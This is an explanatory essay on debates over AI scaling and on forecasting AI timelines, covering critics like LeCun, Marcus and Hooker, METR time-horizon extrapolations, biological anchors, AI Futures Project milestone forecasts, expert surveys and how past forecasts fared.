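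There is some evidence that this works. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* describes a robot that used Meta's V-JEPA 2 to move objects it had never seen. LeCun's new company, AMI Labs, has raised $1.03 billion to develop the approach. But in June 2026, Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* reported that research by people close to LeCun supported JEPA's training target but showed that current models were still brittle.

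Yann LeCun's favorite evidence against language models is driving. 凤凰网's *AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026) reports that he said in Seoul on October 12, 2026, that no robot can yet do a task without training for it, and that no car can drive itself everywhere, though a teenager learns to drive with a few hours of practice. The gap in experience is large. According to the Transformer article, its writer needed 50 supervised hours to qualify for a license in Florida, or about 1,500 miles at 30 miles an hour. Waymo's driving system has covered more than 200 million miles, over 130,000 times as far, plus billions more in simulation.

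Sutskever pointed out a weakness in this comparison. A teenager has been watching the world for years, with eyes and a brain that evolution shaped for it. Sutskever thinks he could recognize cars well enough to drive when he was five. Waymo's system also isn't a language model, so its need for so much data shows that today's machine learning in general is inefficient, not that language models in particular are a dead end.

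Strong evidence against LeCun would be a robot or car that runs on an extended language model and handles unfamiliar tasks as readily as a person does. By late 2026 he could still say that nobody had built one. His claim about planning has held up less well, at least for software. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had about a 50% chance of completing tasks that take people almost five hours. Such tasks require choosing many actions in the right order. LeCun expects language models to do well at code and math because these involve predictable sequences. That keeps his theory consistent with the results, but it also means language models could automate much of AI research without proving him wrong.

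### Marcus and symbolic tools

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has argued for decades that neural networks need to work with symbolic systems, which apply explicit rules to explicit facts. This combination is called neurosymbolic AI. A network learns patterns from examples and can fail on problems unlike them, whereas a rule works on every case it covers.

If a model multiplies two numbers and gets each digit of the 40-digit answer right 99% of the time, with independent mistakes, it gets the whole answer right only 67% of the time. If it instead writes a line of Python to do the multiplication and a computer runs it, the answer is right as long as the code is correct.

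Developers now routinely give language models Python interpreters and other symbolic tools. Dubach, in *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI*, treats this as a sign that scale alone wasn't enough. The practice supports Marcus's view that networks benefit from symbols. It is weaker evidence that they need a fundamentally different design, because an ordinary language model still decides when to use the tool and what to write. Marcus's case would be weaker if such models became reliable on new kinds of problems without any tools, and much stronger if they stayed unreliable even with good ones.

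Marcus's predictions about scaling have a mixed record. In an early post, he warned that data and compute might run short and that some important tasks, such as working out what a speaker implies, might not improve with scale. Lourie and colleagues did later find that fewer than half of the tasks they examined improved in a regular way. According to Dubach, Marcus also sees diminishing returns in the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5, which he says took careful measurement to notice. But the frontier ECI score rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before, which is evidence against diminishing returns. GPT-5 may have seemed like a small step because OpenAI had released several reasoning models between it and GPT-4.

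### Hooker and the returns to size

Sara Hooker, who led research at the AI company Cohere, argues more narrowly in *On the Slow Death of Scaling* that size is becoming a poor guide to performance. According to Dubach, her examples include Llama 3 8B, which beats Falcon 180B, and Aya 23 8B, which beats BLOOM 176B with 4.5% of its parameters. She had earlier asked whether bigger is always better in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), an essay about laws that regulate models based on their training compute.

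These examples are weaker evidence about compute than about parameters. Meta trained Llama 3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, while Falcon 180B had 3.5 trillion. Falcon is 22 times larger, but by the standard formula it used only about five times as much training compute. Llama 3 is also newer, so some of the difference in performance comes from ordinary software progress. Within the Llama 3 generation, where the methods are the same, the larger models are better.

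Hooker thinks models lack the ability to adapt. Developers fix a model's parameters when training ends, so it doesn't learn from its work. In February 2026 she raised $50 million for a startup, Adaption Labs, that tries to change a model's behavior without changing its main parameters. *Former Cohere exec Sara Hooker has raised $50 million* (Kahn, 2026) describes two of its methods. One keeps a collection of small add-on models and chooses among them for each question. The other adjusts the probabilities of the model's possible outputs to suit the task.

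She told Kahn that most companies wouldn't quadruple the size of their models every year because of "saturation in the architecture", and that compute is more useful when a model is answering than during pretraining. Anthropic's disclosure that most of its 2026 models took less than 10²⁶ FLOP fits this view well, but OpenAI's falling pretraining loss doesn't, since the company attributes it partly to compute. Her argument would be much weaker if larger models kept improving as predicted while small adaptive ones failed to keep up. Even if she is right, much of the demand for chips would move from training to inference rather than disappear.

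### Why compute could still be decisive

Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI comes closest to defending pretraining. In November 2026 he argued that pretraining loss is the best single measure of AI's advance, and he expects more new abilities as it falls. His view would be weaker if loss kept falling without bringing new abilities. So far, the bigger problem for it is that loss doesn't measure the gains from reasoning, as he accepts. Reasoning made o3 far more capable than GPT-4o at almost the same loss.

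Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, makes a broader case for scale that doesn't depend on pretraining. In a January 2025 essay about DeepSeek and export controls, he agreed that better methods make training cheaper every year and that companies can shift what they mainly scale, as they had with reinforcement learning. But he argued that companies spend the savings on training smarter models because those models are worth so much. He expected that AI better than almost all people at almost everything would take millions of chips and would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. If it hasn't arrived by the end of 2027, he will have been wrong about at least the date, but a developer keeping the lead for years with far fewer chips than its rivals would be better evidence against his view of compute.

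Beren Millidge, who credits most algorithmic progress to better data, takes a similar middle position in *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026). He says it is obviously true at some level that bigger models with more compute get better, but that achieving this in practice isn't so easy.

Even a revolutionary new method might not make compute less important. In 2026 Sam Altman said he would bet that there is another architecture that improves on the Transformer as much as the Transformer improved on the LSTM. Marcus, in *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, reads this as an admission that scaling has failed, but in the words he quotes, Altman doesn't say that progress will stop without a new architecture.

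The comparison with the LSTM also suggests that a new architecture would most benefit the companies with the most compute. In Gundlach's experiments, the Transformer's efficiency advantage over the LSTM grew roughly as compute^0.42. If a new architecture had the same property, and one company had ten times as much training compute as its rival, its lead in effective compute would grow from 10x to 10 × 10^0.42, or about 26x, once both had switched.

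The smaller company could still get ahead if it found the architecture first and kept it secret. Sutskever doubts such a lead would last long. He told Patel that other companies might not know how the new system worked, but they would know that something different was possible and would start trying to work it out.

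## How are trends turned into dates, and how accurate have the forecasts been?

Amodei's "2026 or 2027" and Sutskever's "5 to 20 years" are personal judgments whose reasoning outsiders can't easily check. Other forecasters explain their methods. Some extend a measured trend to a chosen level of capability. Some estimate how much effective compute that level requires and when developers will have it. Others survey many people and take the median.

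### Extending the time horizon

METR's time horizon is popular for this because its unit, human working time, makes it easy to name a target. A common one is a month of work, or 167 hours. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, at 320 minutes. To reach a month, the horizon has to grow by a factor of

167 × 60 / 320 ≈ 31

which is almost exactly five doublings. The date then depends on how long a doubling takes, and METR's data gives three answers, depending on where the fit starts:

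| Fit starts in | Doubling time | Horizon reaches one work-month |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | July 2028 |
| 2023 | 131 days | September 2027 |
| 2024 | 89 days | February 2027 |

Changing the starting year of the fit moves the forecast date by 17 months, and the data don't show which start is right. The recent fit rests on few models, but it is the better choice if reasoning models changed the pace permanently. If they gave only a temporary boost, a fit over a longer period is better.

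Uncertainty about the starting point matters less. The 95% interval for Opus 4.5's time horizon runs from 170 to 729 minutes, so with a 131-day doubling time the projected work-month date could fall between April 2027 and January 2028. The choice of tasks also affects the date. When METR changed its task suite in January 2026, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days, which brings that date forward by more than five months even though the models were the same. The doubling time fell mainly because the new tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 (by 35% and 57%) and raised GPT-5's by 55%.

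A later result offers a rough test of these forecasts. Starting from Opus 4.5's 320 minutes, the three fits predict a 40-hour horizon in June 2027, December 2026 and August 2026. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report by The Information that METR's November update puts GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, at about a work week, with a doubling time of 3.6 months. The fit from 2024 gave a date about a month too early, and the fit to the whole series gave one nine months too late. This is one model on a changed set of tasks, so it doesn't prove that the fast trend will last. If the trend does last, two more doublings would bring the horizon to a work-month around April 2027.

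### What if the trend bends?

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Gary Marcus objects to extrapolating these trends at all. He calls it the "trillion pound baby fallacy", since a baby that doubles its weight in four months won't keep doubling at that rate until college. He thinks limits on chips or energy, or a shortage of checkable tasks, could end the doubling. *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year*, a forum post from early 2026, predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning no longer made up only a small share of compute spending. METR's November figures show no slowdown yet.

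Others expect the trend line to bend upward. Todd describes the argument that an AI able to plan and correct its errors over several weeks should also manage it over several months. One of his readers replied that a junior programmer who can finish a multi-week feature isn't necessarily ready to lead a million-line project.

A slight bend makes a big difference over a long extrapolation. Ten doublings from Opus 4.5 would give a horizon of about 5,500 hours, or almost three years of work. If the next doubling takes 131 days, the ten together take:

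| Each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|
| 10% shorter | 2.3 years |
| The same | 3.6 years |
| 10% longer | 5.7 years |

METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) notes that changing a similar parameter in a prominent model from the AI Futures Project can move the forecast arrival of automated coding from 2028 to 2050, and that there is little data for setting that parameter.

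*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that no measure of AI capability has a scale on which each extra unit always represents the same improvement, as each degree Celsius represents the same increase in temperature. Without such a scale, one can't say that progress is exponential, and there is good reason to distrust phrases like "twice as much progress". This matters less for predicting when a horizon will reach 167 hours, because the target is on the measured scale itself, but the choice of scale still affects which curve looks natural to extend.

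### Is the time horizon the right thing to extend?

If every horizon is too high by the same factor, correcting the error moves the forecast date later by a fixed amount but doesn't change the trend's slope. Errors that grow over time or with task length are more serious because they do change the slope.

Marcus's main complaint is that the 50% success threshold, he thinks, doesn't measure reliability. Todd estimates that Claude Opus 4.6 can complete 14-hour tasks with 50% success, but only 1-hour tasks with 80% success. If that ratio stays the same, AI would reach work-month tasks at 80% success 3.8 doublings after reaching them at 50%, or about 16 months later at 131 days per doubling.

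METR agrees that some jobs require success rates of 98% or more. But to measure a 99% horizon, it would need around 300 varied tasks in each range of lengths, and its whole suite had about 230. The tasks would also have to be almost flawless, because if 2% were broken, no model could score 99%.

Even the 80% figure is shaky. METR fits its S-curve with the formula

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

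where t is the task's length, h is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) shows that a few failures on very easy tasks can distort both parameters. If Opus 4.6 had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 80% horizon would nearly double, to over two hours. Its 50% horizon would fall from 12 hours to 9, even though the model would have done better. Reasonable alternative curves lower the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%.

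In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin criticizes how METR measured the time people take on tasks. Witkin points out that METR recruited its testers mainly through its staff's professional network, had about three successful attempts per task, and paid people by the hour, which rewards working slowly. However, METR also paid bonuses for speed. Its own analysis found that 80% of individual times were within about 3x of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' guesses were within 4x.

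If all the human task times were double their true values, the forecast date for tasks that take a month of work would move back by only one doubling time. An error that grows with task length would affect the forecast more, and METR can't rule one out. In the January suite, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more and had estimated the rest. METR's list of limitations includes a colleague's warning that this could distort the apparent speed-up in 2025.

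The small number of long tasks also makes individual results fragile. *How to game the METR plot* counted only 14 tasks between one and four hours in the original suite, the range in which the leading models of 2025 fell. By early 2026 the shortage was in longer tasks. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) quotes METR's Joel Becker as saying that adding or removing a single task could move the estimate for Opus 4.6 from 14.5 hours to something like 8 or 20. METR's interval for the model ran from 5 to 66 hours. When METR left out the publicly available tasks, the estimate dropped from 12 hours to a little over 7.

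METR replies that it cares about the long-run slope, which moderate errors barely affect because the tasks span a factor of about 10,000 in length. This is a good defense of the trend since 2019, but a much weaker one of the trend since 2024, which produces the early dates. More long tasks would help, but Lee calculates that paying one person to attempt a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000 at METR's minimum rate of $50 an hour.

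Witkin's strongest objection is that METR's tasks are tidier than real work. METR had scored them for messiness, which covers common features of real work such as changing conditions and mistakes that can't be undone. In the original study, no model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half. METR had found similar rates of improvement on both halves, so messiness would only add another fixed delay. But even the messier half consisted of tasks that a program could score, and developers can train models on such tasks, so results on that half may also overstate what models can do.

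Data from inside AI companies avoids some of this. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives the estimated share of real research tasks that its agents completed on their own. Putting METR's type of S-curve through the two published points for each month gives a rough horizon for real work (taking 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the middle of the two ranges):

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
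| Success on 2–4 hour tasks | 23% | 46% |
| Success on 4–8 hour tasks | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The implied 50% horizon doubled about every five months, somewhat slower than METR's doubling time of 3.6 months. By October it was about the same as the horizon OpenAI's o3 had on METR's tasks 18 months earlier, in April 2025. The 80% horizon barely moved, although estimating it meant extrapolating the curve to tasks far shorter than any in the table.

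Naam also estimates a time horizon of 16 minutes for OpenAI at 80% success, after adjusting for impossible tasks and faulty tools, and about 9 minutes for Google. Converting current ECI scores into time horizons gives figures 33 and 41 times longer. Part of the gap comes from whose time is measured. Naam accepts that an expert in a field might work up to ten times faster than METR's testers, so an OpenAI researcher gets more done in an hour. This difference in speed can't explain why the gap grew on OpenAI's figures, especially at 80% success.

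Some abilities have no trend to extrapolate. In their November update, Kinniment and colleagues added longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models had to design new AI evaluations, and that METR's staff found none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Designing good experiments is a large part of AI research, so a week-long time horizon on programming tasks may be little help in predicting when AI can do all of that research.

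### Working from inputs

Forecasters can avoid choosing a benchmark by asking how much computation a transformative AI would need. The best-known attempt is Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on biological anchors, which used the human brain and evolution as reference points. If a brain performs the equivalent of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, then a billion seconds of life, about 32 years, comes to 10²⁴ FLOP. At the high end, she put the computation of all the nervous systems in evolutionary history at about 10⁴¹ FLOP. Between these, she used scaling laws to estimate how much training neural networks about as powerful as a brain would need.

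GPT-4 used about 20 times as much compute as the human-lifetime anchor without transforming the economy, so the anchor as stated was too low. Cotra had given it little weight. She combined all the anchors into a probability distribution and estimated when a developer could afford each amount of compute. She assumed that the price of computation would halve every 2.5 years, that spending on the largest run would reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years, and that better algorithms would halve the compute required every two to three years. Her median date was about 2050.

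The growth rates matter as much as the anchors. Suppose the requirement is a million times the effective compute of today's largest run:

| Growth in training compute | Software progress | Effective compute grows | Time to reach the requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9x a year (Cotra's price and spending rates) | 1.3x a year (her algorithms) | 2.5x a year | 15 years |
| 1.9x a year | 3x a year | 5.6x a year | 8 years |
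| 5x a year | 3x a year | 15x a year | 5 years |

The biology is the same in every row. The method's weakness is that nobody knows whether the right number is a thousand, a million or a trillion.

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group that published the *AI 2027* scenario in April 2025, also works with effective compute but ties the requirement to current systems. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) forecasts when AI will reach the Automated Coder milestone, at which the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The group's model estimates the effective compute this requires, then simulates how fast developers will get there, accounting for the help they get from AI. They originally set the requirement using METR's time horizon, but nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder,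 or whether any finite one does.

In August 2026 they therefore added two other ways to set it, the revenue of AI companies and coding uplift, which is how many times faster programmers work with AI. A simplified version of the uplift method fits in one line. If u is the current uplift, the part above 1 doubles every T months, and an Automated Coder corresponds to 20x, then

months remaining = T × log₂(19 / (u − 1))

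Daniel Kokotajlo's central values are u = 2 and T = 5, which give 21 months, or May 2028. Other values that the group discusses give very different dates:

| Current uplift | Doubling time of the gain | Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04x (Kokotajlo's approximate lower bound) | 5 months | April 2030 |
| 2x | 5 months | May 2028 |
| 2x | 3.6 months (a rate from staff surveys) | November 2027 |
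| 4x (Anthropic staff survey) | 5 months | September 2027 |

The lower bound comes from a METR study that found an uplift of 1.04x to 1.2x. METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. So the date depends heavily on a quantity that nobody has measured well. The group found it encouraging that its three methods gave similar dates, but this is only mild support, since all three feed into the same model and the same people chose the parameters.

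Lifland, Halstead and colleagues changed their forecasts within three months because of METR's study of Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), they calculate that AI was speeding up Anthropic's overall progress by 1.7x. (This is higher than the 1.6x calculated earlier because they use METR's rounded 2x speed-up instead of 1.9x.) They now forecast a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI.

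They used several methods to reach this forecast. Extending the recent rate at which AI gains "research taste", the ability to choose good experiments, gives July or September 2027. Extending Anthropic's figures for how much of its research AI automates gives late 2027, and extending staff reports of uplift gives mid-2028. Among runs of their full model that match METR's 1.7x, the median is February 2027, but it moves later if the runs must also show a speed-up of only 1.2x in May.

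Most of these estimates depend on data from one company, much of it not public, so they could all be wrong together. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. If they are right, extrapolations that assume a strong AI contribution give dates that are too early. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, finds METR's conclusion unsurprising but still puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

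### Asking people, and what they think the question is

Surveys give later dates. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good records on other questions). In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert put artificial general intelligence (AGI) at 2050 and the median superforecaster at 2047. AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed 2,778 authors of AI papers in late 2023. Metaculus, a public forecasting site, combines predictions from anyone who takes part.

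These sources disagree by decades, but they aren't answering the same question:

| Source | Milestone | Median or central date | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures, November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| AI Futures, August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027, January 2029 or January 2030, by author | Progress as fast as technically feasible |
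| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI | August 2028 | None |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | First general AI | October 2032 | None |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | AGI | 2047 (superforecasters), 2050 (experts) | AGI arrives before 2100 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2047 | Science continues without major disruption |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Machines could fully automate every occupation | 2116 | Science continues without major disruption |

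An Automated Coder only has to replace programmers at one company. The institute's AGI has to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Metaculus's easier question requires a single system to do well on several tests, including a school math exam and an old video game. Its harder question also requires a robot to assemble a model car from instructions, so a forecaster could reasonably expect superhuman AI researchers before Metaculus's "general" AI.

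The wording of a question can affect forecasts even when the milestones are similar. The two AI Impacts questions describe nearly the same milestone, since a machine that can do every task can presumably do every job, but the answers are 69 years apart. Many respondents can't have had a firm date in mind. The answer for tasks was also 13 years earlier than in the 2022 survey.

The forecasts' differing assumptions account for more of the spread. The institute's panel gave an 80% chance that AGI would arrive before 2100, and its median dates assume that it does. The experts' answers therefore imply roughly a 40% chance (half of 80%) of AGI by 2050, and an unconditional median would be later. The AI Futures dates are earlier than they would otherwise be because they assume that nobody deliberately slows down. If companies or governments do slow down, a missed date won't show that the forecast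 was wrong.

Even after allowing for all this, forecasters still disagree. The August update's three authors used the same definition and model, but Kokotajlo's 80% range for an Automated Coder ran from January 2027 to April 2030, and Eli Lifland's ran from June 2027 to October 2070.

### How past forecasts turned out

In August 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt paid forecasters on the platform Hypermind to predict four benchmark scores. One benchmark was MATH, a set of high-school competition problems on which the best model scored 6.9%. The forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022 and 52% by June 2025. Steinhardt reported the first results in *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (2022):

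| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Best actual score |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Recognizing actions in video | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Recognizing images altered to fool the model | 70.4% | 66.6% |

In one year, models made the progress on MATH that forecasters had expected to take almost four. But models progressed less than forecast on the altered images, so the forecasters hadn't underestimated AI on every test.

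The Forecasting Research Institute had similar results from a tournament it held in 2022. Both superforecasters and AI experts underestimated progress, though the experts did somewhat better. Participants gave probabilities for benchmark scores in mid-2025. For the scores that models actually reached, superforecasters had given probabilities of 9.3% on MATH, 7.2% on MMLU and 20.1% on QuALITY, a test of reading long passages. AI experts had given 21.4%, 25% and 43.5%. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which superforecasters had expected in 2035 and experts in 2030. In 2026 the institute said that recent benchmark results suggested its newer expert panel was also substantially underestimating progress.

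It is easier to see why Cotra's forecast missed. In 2022 she moved her median from about 2050 to about 2040, partly because she had come to think that AI able to automate AI research would be enough. Her assumption about algorithms now looks the furthest off. She assumed that the computing power required would halve every 2.5 years, which gives a fourfold gain from 2020 to 2025. Even 3x a year, the low end of the estimates discussed earlier, gives a 243-fold gain over the same period. Her spending assumption of $1 billion was, if anything, too high, since Epoch AI puts the cost of Grok 4, the largest known training run of 2025, at $490 million.

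Recent forecasts of the time horizon have also tended to underestimate progress. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* predicted 24 hours by the end of 2026, with a 20% chance of more than about 40 hours. GPT-6 Astra reached about 40 hours in September. Lee, extending the older and slower trend in April 2026, expected week-long tasks "some time next year". But Todd's estimate for Claude Mythos Preview was too high: he predicted an 80% horizon of about 6 hours, and Naam gives METR's figure as 4 hours.

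*AI 2027* predicted faster progress than has occurred in most respects. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues judged that reality was moving at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. The scenario has AI match the best human programmers in March 2027, 23 months after publication. If the slower pace held, this would happen between June 2027 and January 2028. That is a small error for a detailed scenario that many people dismissed as science fiction. But Naam calculates that the scenario's predictions for the length of tasks AI could complete by late 2026 are more than 100 times too long for real work at OpenAI and Google.

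On one measure, the speed-up that METR attributes to AI, Anthropic is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, according to the November update. Even the most aggressive of the group's August forecasts, Kokotajlo's, gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up of at least 1.7x by November. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected 1.15x to 1.3x for the year, according to Mowshowitz. Either AI helps researchers more than expected from its abilities, or METR's estimate is too high.

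The group's forecasts have changed direction more than once. Kokotajlo wrote in late 2025 that progress seemed somewhat slower than in the scenario, according to Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*. 一色's *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？* reports that the model's December 2025 version put an Automated Coder in May 2031 and superintelligence in July 2034. Eight months later, all three authors had medians for the Automated Coder at least 16 months earlier, and by November they expected the harder milestone in 2027. Forecasters should respond to new evidence, but swings this large suggest that their dates depend heavily on the last few results.

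Forecasters have usually underestimated progress on benchmarks of math, knowledge and programming, but their errors about real-world effects have gone both ways. The benchmark record is probably a little biased, because people choose benchmarks that they expect models to improve on soon, and METR says it does the same with its tasks. At the start of 2025, AI Digest, a site that explains AI trends, asked several hundred people to predict that year's results. They were fairly accurate about benchmarks, but the leading companies' revenue was nearly twice their median forecast. In early 2026 Anthropic's revenue grew even faster, at an annualized rate of 81x by Todd's figures. However, AI working alone on real research tasks was still succeeding much less often than the benchmark trends implied.
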